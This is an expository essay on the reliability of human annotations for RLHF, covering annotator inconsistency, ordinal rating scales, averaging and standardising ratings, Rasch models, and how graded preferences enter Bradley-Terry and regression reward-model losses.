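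The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Li and colleagues deliberately made variants of each prompt that differed in harmfulness, and all 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of those pairs to be the same request in different words. For those three, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. This is a better estimate of framing inconsistency, although it relies on only three pairs and on one researcher's opinion that they are equivalent.

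### Errors that cancel and errors that lean

The direction of people's inconsistencies can matter more than their size. One pair of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms is about how to reverse-engineer an app. One prompt asks what a security researcher would do, and the other comes from someone studying penetration testing. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points for 22% of annotators, but the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3 because the individual differences went in both directions.

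Another pair asks for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. Here 24% of annotators differed by more than 30 points, which is about the same, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Hiring ten times as many annotators would do nothing to close that gap. (The milder wording could describe a reckless operator rather than a saboteur, so part of the gap may be a real difference in meaning.)

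The layout of a task can also push everyone's answers the same way. In an experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when they labelled hate speech on the same screen, but 33.8% in one of the versions that asked for the two labels in turn. Earlier items can also affect ratings. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported tending to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. Effects like this mostly become random noise if each annotator sees the items in a different random order, but not if everyone sees the same order.

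Errors that cancel in an average rating can still distort pairwise data. Suppose annotators answer at random on 20% of comparisons. A response that would otherwise win 90% of the time now wins 82%, and one that would win 60% of the time wins 58%. In logits, the first difference in reward shrinks by 31%, from 2.20 to 1.52, and the second by 20%, from 0.41 to 0.32. The ranking stays the same, but a developer can't correct the differences by changing β because they shrink by different proportions.

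Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data after reversing some of the labels. Reversing about 16% of them at random halved the average gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected responses in a small model, and reversing about 33% did the same in a larger one. But reversing 10% lowered the models' accuracy in predicting choices by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would probably not notice the problem.

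Wu also found that the models learned almost nothing when the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps were reversed, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. This is a little worrying because real annotators are least consistent on close pairs. But an annotator who guesses still gets half of the close pairs right, so ordinary inconsistency should do less damage than Wu's reversals.

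Ghafouri and colleagues argue that less consistent annotators in PluriHarms tend to be more lenient. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average than the other half's. They also simulated groups of five annotators and took the majority verdict on whether each prompt was harmful, meaning a rating above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

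I would put less weight on this result than the paper does, because its measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated items. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rates a mild privacy question at 10 and an alarming one at 90 looks inconsistent, even if they judged each question carefully. In the appendix, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 did when only the inconsistent half voted. The 17 are 11% of all 150 prompts, and the share reaches about 18.6% only when the 11 are added. Most PluriHarms prompts are borderline by design, so removing half of the annotators at random would presumably change some verdicts too.

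### Why an answer changes

Ghafouri and colleagues sort unstable answers into four categories, using ideas from survey research and psychology. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no real opinion but gives one because they were asked. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to some political questions were close to random when interviewers repeated the questions months later.

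A *constructed preference* is an opinion that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out. Psychologists have found, for example, that people will choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher number. This is a problem for anyone who converts ratings into pairs, because even the order of the options depends on whether the researcher asks for a choice or a number.

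The remaining categories are genuine preferences, which may still be unsettled, and failures of the instrument, such as a confusing task or an annotator who didn't read the response. The researchers applied the scheme to the 44 identical PRISM items.

| Category | Cases | Example | Ratings | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to a greeting | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
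| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Instrument failure | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 | Use for training |

All 44 cases were in the sample because their ratings differed by at least 15 points, so we can't estimate from the table what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a real preference about the content. They classified all 18 small-talk cases as non-attitudes because they couldn't imagine one.

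The way PRISM collected its ratings may explain this. In the opening turn, participants rated up to four responses side by side, and the conversation continued with the model they rated highest. The same greeting could get 100 next to three clumsy ones and 10 next to three charming ones. The rating would then be a poor measure of the greeting on its own, though the participant would still have preferred some responses to others.

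Wu has more direct evidence that opinions about responses can be weakly held. Fifty annotators picked the better of two responses and then explained their choice. On four trials per annotator, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Annotators didn't report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and many explained why the rejected response was better. Some may have forgotten the text, since the page showed only one response, and other explanations still fitted the original choice. But if people can defend either response, they probably didn't have a strong reason for their choice.

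One objection Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that richer statistical models, with separate error rates for each annotator and each item, would account for the inconsistency. They accept that such models are available, but argue that an error rate doesn't distinguish a response that contains no information from one that is informative as long as the wording stays fixed.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, because it persists among annotators who pass attention checks. The kidney study supports this. Errors can be expected to cancel out in the average ratings of a large dataset only if they aren't systematic. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how much systematic errors affect trained models.

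### Consistent answers to a different question

An annotator can pass these tests and still not measure what the developer wants. To one person "helpful" means informative, to another emotionally supportive, and to a third practical. Each could give stable ratings of a different attribute, and a reward model trained on all three would learn a mixture. Asking the same people again wouldn't reveal this. Researchers have to interview annotators about what they took the question to mean, or look for items that different groups treat differently.

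The similarity ratings may be an example. Annotators barely changed their own ratings when they saw a pair again, but they agreed only weakly with one another about similarity of meaning. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted people's own views.

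The wording of the question can change which attribute people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compared a neutral question with versions that steered people towards a particular way of comparing two pieces of behaviour. When the researchers learned rewards on the assumption that people had compared them that way, the reworded questions led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the neutral one. A developer who knows which attribute matters can therefore word the question so that people's answers reflect it more closely.

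### The annotator's state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that annotators under sustained strain, for example from distressing material, come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. Suppose 20% of annotations come from people in this state, and it raises their probability of picking the comforting response by 15 percentage points. A pair that would have split 50–50 then splits 53–47, which gives the comforting response a reward advantage of about 0.12 logits. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that response by about 3.3.

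Adding more annotators in the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. People who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of prompts may also give correlated ratings, which makes the average less precise. With a correlation of 0.1 within teams of 200, the average from 1,000 annotators is only about as precise as the average from 48 independent ones.

These numbers are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain changes preference labels. They propose auditing public models' answers to 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, to see whether comforting language is concentrated where the hypothesis predicts. The audit could detect the style but not its cause, since a company may want its product to sound warm. To test the cause, researchers would need to know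 what each annotator had viewed and for how long.

Public datasets rarely record workload, breaks or earlier tasks. They usually contain prompts, responses and choices, often with timestamps and sometimes with annotator IDs. Most also lack the repeated and reworded items that the simpler consistency tests require. Repeats are cheap to add, though. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a project that collects 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each could repeat 5% of them for another $250.

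## Averaging ratings

Developers average several annotators' ratings to score a single response, or average ratings across many responses to decide which of two models is better. Either way, the result depends on the numbers assigned to the categories as well as on the categories annotators chose, and it would even if every annotator gave the same ratings each time.

### When new labels reverse a comparison

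Suppose two annotators rate two responses on a five-point scale. Both give response A a 3, and they give response B a 1 and a 4. A's mean is 3 and B's is 2.5, so A ranks higher. If we relabel the five categories 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, their order and the annotators' judgements stay the same. But B's mean rises to 3.5 while A's stays at 3, so B now ranks higher.

To see what the comparison depends on, we can build each mean out of steps. A response's mean is the lowest label plus, for each step on the scale, the size of the step times the share of annotators who rated the response above it. Both annotators put A above the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, but only one put B above them. One annotator put B above the step from 3 to 4, and neither put A there. If *g* is the size of a step, A's lead is

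$$
\bar{A} - \bar{B} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(g_{12} + g_{23} - g_{34})
$$

A wins if the distance from 1 to 3 is greater than the distance from 3 to 4. Knowing the order of the categories isn't enough to determine whether it is.

The same sum shows when the choice of labels can't change which model has the higher mean. Suppose that at every step, the share of annotators who put A above it is at least as large as the share who put B above it, and at some step it is larger. Then A has the higher mean whatever the sizes of the steps. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. As Larroulet Philippi explains, a comparison of means survives every order-preserving relabelling if and only if one set of ratings dominates the other. If one step favours B, we can stretch that step until it outweighs all the others. For example, ratings of 3 and 4 dominate ratings of 1 and 4, but ratings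 of 3 and 3 don't dominate 1 and 4. Dominance is most likely to fail when one model is steady and the other is erratic, with more very good responses and more very bad ones.

Even if we know only that the steps never get larger as we go up the scale, A must beat B, because the step from 3 to 4 can't be larger than either of the two below it. Larroulet Philippi notes that a weaker condition, second-order stochastic dominance, is enough to rank two averages on scales of this kind.

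The result of a significance test can depend on the numbers assigned to the categories, even when the direction of the difference does not. In *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, Williams (2021) imagines two pet owners who rate their satisfaction with life at 4 and 3, and two people without pets who rate theirs at 2 and 1. Both pet owners gave higher ratings than both people without pets, so the pet owners' average is higher under any numbering that keeps the categories in order. A t-test on these ratings gives p = 0.106, which is not significant, but if the four categories are numbered 0, 1, 1000 and 1002 instead, it gives p < 0.001. A test that uses only ranks gives p = 0.33 both times.

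### Ratings as utilities

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) appear to have been the first to analyse ratings of generated text with utility theory, in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. They treat a rating as an annotator's estimate of one text's utility, so a model's mean rating estimates its expected utility. Mean ratings then rank models as the annotator would, provided the annotator's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and the ratings behave like utilities.

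They first object that researchers average ordinal ratings as if they were cardinal utilities, which form an interval scale. They cite a count in which 31 of 38 papers that used such scales treated the steps as equal, and only one of the papers gave a reason. Careful wording can encourage annotators to think in equal steps, but can't guarantee it.

Averages can mislead even if the steps *are* equal, because ratings are rounded utilities. Suppose an annotator has a precise utility between 0 and 5 for each response and rounds it up to a whole number. Model X's responses are all worth 3.0. Half of model Y's are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1. X is better on average, by 3.0 to 2.6. But X gets only 3s, while Y gets equal numbers of 3s and 4s, so Y has the higher mean rating, by 3.5 to 3.0.

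If *u* is the utility of a response and *ρ* is the amount that rounding adds to it, the mean rating is the average of *u* plus the average of *ρ*. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's Proposition 1 is that ratings flatter whichever model gains more from rounding. Proposition 2 is that if X is truly better, the ratings still put Y ahead whenever

$$
\mathbb{E}[u(X)] - \mathbb{E}[u(Y)] < \mathbb{E}[\rho(Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\rho(X)]
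$$

In the example, X's true lead is 0.4, and rounding adds 0.9 to Y and nothing to X. Checking for dominance wouldn't recover X's lead, which was lost when the annotator rounded. Y's ratings dominate X's, so no set of labels would put X ahead.

Rounding adds less than one point, so it can only reverse a comparison between models that are within a point of each other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that such close comparisons are common, since new models are often small improvements on old ones. But their example is contrived, because X's responses are all at the very top of a category and Y's are near the bottom of theirs. If both models' responses are spread over several categories, rounding will add about half a point to each model's average, and these additions will mostly cancel. Some evidence from surveys also suggests that rounding does little harm. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) report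 in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* that discrete and continuous versions of a question about life satisfaction gave nearly identical regression results.

The ends of the scale are probably a bigger problem. A superb response and a very good one may both get a 5, the highest score. Wright and Linacre (1989), in *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval*, explain that the relation between raw scores and the underlying quantity is nearly linear in the middle of the range and bends towards the ends. This is why averaging scores so often seems to work. A developer who compares two strong models that both get mostly 5s is using the part of the scale where averaging works worst. Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem. Williams notes that a sum of many ratings may look more like a normal distribution, but adding them up doesn't establish which differences are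 equal.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also doubt the independence axiom, which requires a preference between two models to stay the same when we mix the same third model into both. Suppose a company prefers one of two chatbots, neither of which ever swears. If both instead produced offensive text 1% of the time, and the company would have to withdraw either one, it would no longer care which was better. Their expected utilities would still differ, so expected utility doesn't represent this company's preferences.

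### One person's 10 and another person's 90

On a 100-point slider, one annotator may give only scores from 0 to 10 and another only scores from 90 to 100. If each rates a different model, the lenient annotator's model wins by at least 80 points, however bad it is. If both rate both models, this gap cancels when we compare the models' means. But if one annotator uses a wider range of the scale than the other, that difference doesn't cancel.

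| Annotator | Model X | Model Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 0 to 10 | 9 | 1 | X by 8 |
| Uses 90 to 100 | 99 | 91 | X by 8 |
| Uses 0 to 100 | 40 | 60 | Y by 20 |
| Mean | 49.3 | 50.7 | Y by 1.3 |

Two of the three annotators prefer X by almost as much as their ranges allow, and the third mildly prefers Y, yet Y has the higher average rating. The third annotator may care more than the other two, but we can't tell from the ratings because each person's scale has its own zero and unit.

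Boutilier (2003) studied a version of this problem in which software must make decisions for a user whose utilities are uncertain. One approach is to average over the utility functions the user might have, but the decision then depends on which of several equivalent sets of numbers represents each function. According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, Boutilier proved that such averages are sound if preferences are continuous and a condition called extremum equivalence holds. Annotators meet this condition if they all agree on which outcomes are best and worst, and on the value of each.

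This works like the Celsius scale, where two fixed points, the freezing and boiling points of water, set both the zero and the unit. Some evaluations ask annotators to score each text relative to one reference text, which is an improvement but gives only one fixed point.

In machine translation, an evaluator can set both ends of the scale by showing annotators a correct translation and a hopeless one. For stories or open-ended conversation, there is no single best response for everyone to agree on. PRISM labels the ends of its slider "Terrible" and "Perfect", but each participant had to decide what a perfect answer would be. Even if everyone agreed on the endpoints, giving those endpoints the same values for each person treats the distance from worst to best as equally important to everyone. That may be a fair way to count people, but it is a decision about fairness rather than a finding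 from the ratings.

Boutilier's condition is sufficient for averages to be comparable, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky don't show that it is necessary. Averages may still be comparable without it, but only if something else supplies the common zero and unit.

A popular candidate is standardising, or z-scoring, which subtracts each annotator's mean from their ratings and divides by their standard deviation. This gives everyone the same average and the same spread, but not the same endpoints. Suppose one annotator rates four responses 0, 0, 0 and 100, and another rates the same four 0, 100, 100 and 100. Both annotators' ratings run from 0 for the first response to 100 for the last. After standardising, the last response scores 1.73 from the first annotator and 0.58 from the second, so their endpoints no longer match.

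Standardising also assumes that everyone's true opinions have the same average and spread. An annotator who happens to see only excellent responses still ends up with a mean of zero. If an annotator thinks all the responses are about equally good, standardising magnifies the tiny differences between their ratings, much as GRPO does with groups of near-ties. Standardising can't correct unequal steps either. If the step from 1 to 2 is larger than the step from 2 to 3 for some annotator, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation still treats the two steps as equal.

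Psychometricians have a more careful method, the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates how strict each rater is. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

$$
\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k
$$

The left side is the log-odds that a rater chooses category *k* over the one below it. On the right, θ is the level of the thing being rated, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the rater's severity and τₖ is a threshold for the category. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, recommend this method for leaderboards, where a lenient judge can lift one model above another. In their simulations of 30 models, combining it with pairwise choices usually recovered the true ranking from fewer judgements than simple averages needed. Howcroft and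 Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, also found by simulation that methods designed for ordinal ratings are better at detecting small differences between systems. These are good reasons to prefer such methods to plain averages, at least if real raters resemble the simulated ones. But each rater has only one severity parameter, which shifts all of that rater's thresholds together, so the method can adjust for strict or lenient raters but not for those who spread their scores across the whole slider.

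The Rasch model can also reveal a category that is never the most likely answer, whatever comment is being rated. This happens when the thresholds between categories are out of order. Sachdeva and Boudol used a collection of social media comments that 11,143 people had labelled for signs of hate speech. The collection's designers had cut the question about genocide from five possible answers to two because its thresholds were out of order. Nine language models rated comments on the original scales, and their thresholds were badly out of order for the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanisation. Yet the models agreed well with one another about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, so raters can agree about which category to pick even when the categories poorly measure how far apart the comments are.

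### Stories by GPT-3

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compared averaging ratings with their own method, system-level probabilistic assessment. Ninety crowdworkers read stories that a human and four sizes of GPT-3 (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest) had written for five prompts. They did not know which of the five writers was human. They rated each story from 1 to 5 and, based on everything they had read, estimated the percentage chance that one writer was better than another. An average estimate well above or below 50% counts as a preference.

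| Expected result | Estimated chance that the first is better | First minus second in mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ada worse than the human | 42% | −0.82 |
| Babbage better than ada | 69% | 0.64 |
| Curie better than babbage | 63% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci better than curie | 58% | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Human and davinci equal | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 |

The probability estimates matched all five expectations, but the mean ratings matched only the first two. In particular, the mean ratings put davinci significantly above the human writer.

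None of the expectations came from an independent measure of what these crowdworkers preferred. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky based three of them on the original GPT-3 paper's view that larger versions write better text. They based the other two on a study by Clark and colleagues, in which people could tell human writing from GPT-2's but not from davinci's. Ada is not much larger than GPT-2, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected people to prefer human writing to ada's and to be indifferent between human writing and davinci's. But a reader who can't tell which story a person wrote might still enjoy davinci's more, in which case the ratings were right.

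The mean ratings also put the four sizes of GPT-3 in the expected order. Two of the differences were too small to be significant, so the ratings look insensitive here rather than reversed. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that the sample was large enough, because tests at the observed effect sizes would have had a power close to 1. This is hard to reconcile with the results, because a difference of the observed size would have been significant in a test with that much power to detect it.

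The experiment also changed two things at once, by asking people to compare writers directly and to judge writers as a whole instead of single stories. Either change could have made the answers more sensitive, even if the steps on the five-point scale were equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also averaged the probability estimates, which are numbers from 0 to 100, across people. They consider probabilities comparable by nature, but one person's 60% could easily express the same opinion as another's 90%. They acknowledge that their method doesn't measure how large a preference is.

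### Football numbers

Stevens held that means are, strictly speaking, improper for ordinal data, and researchers have argued about the rule ever since. Williams notes that Stevens himself allowed "a kind of pragmatic sanction" for averaging ordinal scores, because it often led to fruitful results.

The best-known attack on the rule is a short story that Frederic Lord published in 1953, which Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) retell in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*. A professor who feels guilty about averaging students' grades retires and sells football shirt numbers from a vending machine. The first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. A statistician compares the team's mean with the mean of all the numbers in the machine and concludes that such a low mean would rarely occur by chance. The professor objects that shirt numbers only tell players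 apart, so nobody should average them. Lord's much-quoted answer is that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The professor then draws many more samples, finds only two with means as low, and accepts that somebody tampered with the machine.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom argue that Lord's example doesn't free statistics from the restrictions of scale types, because the statistician who averaged mere names still obeyed Stevens's rule. His conclusion is about how far the machine is biased towards low numbers, not about the players, and the mean measures that bias on an interval scale. They show this by defining a way to combine two machines, drawing from each in turn, which gives a bias halfway between the two. Lord himself wrote a year later that a conclusion about an ordinal property that is meant to hold on any scale calls for statistics that don't depend on the scale, but by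 2009 only three publications had cited this follow-up.

The same distinction applies to ratings. If a developer wants to predict whether the next thousand annotators will click on higher numbers for model X than for model Y, comparing mean ratings is enough. That is all the developer needs to know if the goal is a higher star rating in an app store. But reward modelling is normally meant to capture whether X's responses are better on average. The ratings then stand for quality, so it matters whether the steps between them represent equal differences in quality.

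Williams mentions two further objections to Stevens's rule. The first is that statistical tests make assumptions about how data and errors are distributed, not about types of scale. This is true but doesn't help much, because unequal steps can break those assumptions, for example by bending what would otherwise be a straight-line relationship. The second, which I think is better, is that a researcher may not care whether a result survives every possible relabelling. Nobody believes that the four levels of life satisfaction are really 0, 1, 1000 and 1002, so it is odd to give up a conclusion because it would fail if they were.

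Larroulet Philippi similarly argues that a researcher would have to be certain that the steps are wildly unequal to hold that a higher mean is *no* evidence of higher average quality. Hardly anyone is that certain, even about the Mohs scale. Mohs thought its steps were fairly similar except for the last, from 9 to 10, and later measurements largely supported him.

### How uneven real scales are

Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how unequal people's steps are. Their index is the standard deviation of the steps divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale.

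In one study, 1,127 people in the United States and Britain rated their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, then arranged sliders on a line to show how far apart they had taken the eleven answers to be. The sliders started in random positions, which have an average index of about 0.3. Among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average index was 0.17 after corrections for low effort and for people who said they had meant the steps to be equal. About 36% said so, and very few people were above 0.5. A different method, comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, gave an index of 0.14.

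Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. For about 60% of them, some increasing relabelling could reverse the sign. The figure fell to about 25% if the relabelling could be no more uneven than the average respondent's scale. Most of these estimates were for control variables that the papers didn't print. Of the estimates that the papers' conclusions relied on and that were significant at the 5% level, hardly any could be reversed by a relabelling this mild.

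The labels 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 score 0.33 on the same index, well above average. But much less unevenness is enough to erase A's win over B. The two responses tie if the four steps are in the proportions 2, 2, 4 and 3, which gives an index of only 0.17. So a comparison based on two ratings per response can be fragile even under realistic spacing, though only if the unevenness takes this form, with a large step from 3 to 4.

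The wellbeing results are encouraging for developers who find a large, statistically clear difference between two models' mean ratings, but less so when the means are close, since estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 often lost their significance under plausible relabellings. The respondents rated their own lives on an eleven-point scale, and annotators who rate chatbot responses on a five-point scale may space the categories differently. Kaiser and Lepinteur deliberately leave aside whether one person's 6 means the same as another's, so their results don't help with annotators who use different parts of the scale.

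Relabelling changed the relative sizes of effects much more than their signs. Unemployment and income still affected life satisfaction in the expected directions under most plausible relabellings, but the extra income needed to make up for being unemployed varied substantially.

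## Subtracting ratings and regressing on them

Mean ratings can help developers compare two models, but to train a reward model they have to turn each judgement into a loss. They can subtract one rating from another to make a preference pair, or train the reward model to predict the rating itself. If the judgements are graded comparisons, they can give each grade a number and add that number to the Bradley-Terry loss.

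### Pairs made from ratings

If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the ratings of two responses to the same prompt, the developer computes

$$
d = s_1 - s_2
$$

and marks the first response as chosen if *d* is positive and the second if *d* is negative.

If the developer uses only the sign of *d*, the distances between ratings don't matter. Ratings of 5 and 4 produce the same pair as ratings of 5 and 1, and relabelling the scale doesn't change the pair as long as it keeps the order. This is true of one annotator's ratings, but if *s*₁ and *s*₂ are averages, relabelling can reverse the sign. If *d* also represents how much better the chosen response is, equal differences must represent equal improvements, so going from 4 (very good) to 5 (excellent) must be as big an improvement as going from 1 (bad) to 2 (poor).

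Subtracting ratings also loses information. Two responses that both get a 3 have a difference of zero, so they produce no preference pair. But ratings are rounded, so an annotator who compares the two responses side by side may still prefer one.

To find out how often this happens, we need ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published such a dataset, with about 10,000 prompts and two responses to each. Annotators rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then said whether one response was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, with no option for a tie. The researchers coded these answers from −3 to 3, skipping 0. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar codes and rounded the result, so a final score of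 0 means that the annotators disagreed. (The averaging already treats the grades as an interval scale. Because there is no 0 option, it also makes the step from "slightly worse" to "slightly better" twice as large as the others.)

When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still preferred one overall in 45.5% of cases. Some of these preferences may be an artefact of the guidelines, which told annotators to pick the shorter response if they considered the two otherwise tied.

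The differences in ratings did contain information about strength of preference. Their correlation with the graded comparisons was 0.90, and in 93.4% of the strong preferences the ratings differed by 3 or 4 points. But annotators rated the two responses just before comparing them, so they may have tried to keep their answers consistent. The correlation also doesn't show that the steps between ratings are equal. A better test would be whether pairs rated 5 and 4 receive the same mix of grades as pairs rated 2 and 1.

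Ratings agree with comparisons much less when annotators see one response at a time. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated responses from 1 to 7, seeing them either one at a time or in pairs. The rankings from the two sets of ratings disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of these disagreements may be ties in one set that annotators broke in the other. The paper attributes the disagreement to people paying attention to different qualities when they can compare responses.

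### Predicting the rating

A regression reward model learns to output the rating directly. If *s* is the rating of response *y*, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2
$$

Squared-error loss assumes that predicting 4 for a response rated 5 is exactly as bad as predicting 1 for a response rated 2. The mean minimises expected squared error, so the reward estimates the average rating that similar responses would get.

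Because the reward is an average, relabelling the categories can change which response ranks first. A response certain to get a 4 has a higher reward than one equally likely to get a 5 or a 2, but a lower reward if the top label is 10 instead of 5. Collecting more ratings would only give a better estimate of the same mean. Katoch and colleagues make this point about leaderboards, saying that treating ordinal scores as interval data produces errors that more data can't fix.

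Regression has the advantage that its rewards keep the meaning of the labels. In HelpSteer2, 0 means not helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful, and the regression model's predictions typically stay within that range. The best Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard benchmark, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. A developer who wants to discard all unhelpful responses can set a threshold for the regression model but not for the Bradley-Terry model.

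### Putting a number on "much better"

Graded comparisons don't have to go through ratings. One option is to subtract a margin *m* inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)
$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta experimented with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better" for Llama 2. Using these margins assumes that the grades are equally spaced, that the strongest preference is three times as large as a slight one, and that each step is worth one logit.

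With margins, reward differences also no longer match choice probabilities. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer B to A, 25% prefer A to B, and everyone gives the same grade. Without a margin, the loss is lowest when B's reward is 1.10 higher than A's, which correctly predicts a 75% chance of choosing B. The loss is lowest at a difference of 1.78 with a margin of 1, and at 3.70 with a margin of 3. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 3.70 would mean that 98% of people choose B.

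Wang and colleagues propose multiplying the loss by the grade instead:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)
$$

This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. It assumes that one strong preference should count as much as three slight ones, though it doesn't require the rewards to differ by any particular amount. Suppose three annotators find A slightly better and one finds B much better. Each side has a total weight of 3, so A and B get the same reward, although A won three of the four comparisons. If the developer had numbered the grades 1, 2 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3, B would get the higher reward, so the numbers given to the grades can change how the reward model ranks two responses.

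Wang and colleagues' guidelines for annotators make it hard to justify treating one grade as a fixed multiple of another. Annotators should choose "much better" if only one response is correct, if only one follows the instructions, or if the two differ greatly in readability. "Slightly better" covers minor differences and matters of taste. The grades describe kinds of flaws, so a wrong date and a wrong dose both count as incorrect, even if one error is much more serious.

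### Results on the same prompts

Wang and colleagues trained these kinds of reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and evaluated them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that test whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Training method | Starting from Llama | Starting from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 | |
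| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry scaled by grade | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| The same, on pairs made from ratings | | 92.9 |

The best regression model and the scaled Bradley-Terry model did about equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data doesn't matter much, as long as the training method uses all the information in it. They suggest that the scaled loss beat the margin loss because a margin penalises the model heavily even when it ranks the responses correctly. If the model correctly scores a "much better" response 1 point above the other, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is only 0.94. If it scores that response 3 points below the other, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15.

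These differences are small and give only weak support for a theory. With 2,985 tasks, a score near 93% has a standard error of about half a point, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose among several checkpoints of each model. The regression models also had more training data. The Bradley-Terry models trained only on pairs with a clear preference, and after the researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed, about 7,100 of the 10,000 pairs were left for training and validation.

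Real comparisons raised the regression model's score from 93.0 to 93.7, but pairs made from ratings did not improve it. This is not very surprising, because the regression model had already learned from the same ratings. A better test is DPO, which trained the Llama model on one kind of pair or the other. On AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, the Llama model scored 38.1 before training, 40.4 after training on real comparisons and 32.6 after training on converted ratings. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, both kinds of training lowered the score, from 55.7 to 52.8 with real comparisons and to 47.7 with converted ratings.

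Unequal steps probably don't explain the poor results of the converted ratings, since ordinary DPO uses only the sign of the difference between two ratings. Wang and colleagues argue that the results are poor because annotators who rate responses individually have different expectations from those who rank them, and because ratings can't capture a preference between two responses with the same score.

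The RewardBench scores don't show whether the distances between rewards are right, because any increasing transformation of a model's rewards would leave its score unchanged. If better distances led to better policies, the improvement might appear when the grades are used in DPO. But the ordinary, margin and scaled versions of DPO scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 on AlpacaEval, and these differences are smaller than the standard errors of about 1.7.

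### Grades as shares of people

Developers can also treat a grade as a probability. If *p* is the number assigned to the grade and Δ is the difference between the two rewards, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)
$$

This is lowest when Δ equals the logit of *p*. A grade assigned *p* = 0.75 has a target difference of 1.10, and one assigned *p* = 0.95 has a target difference of 2.94.

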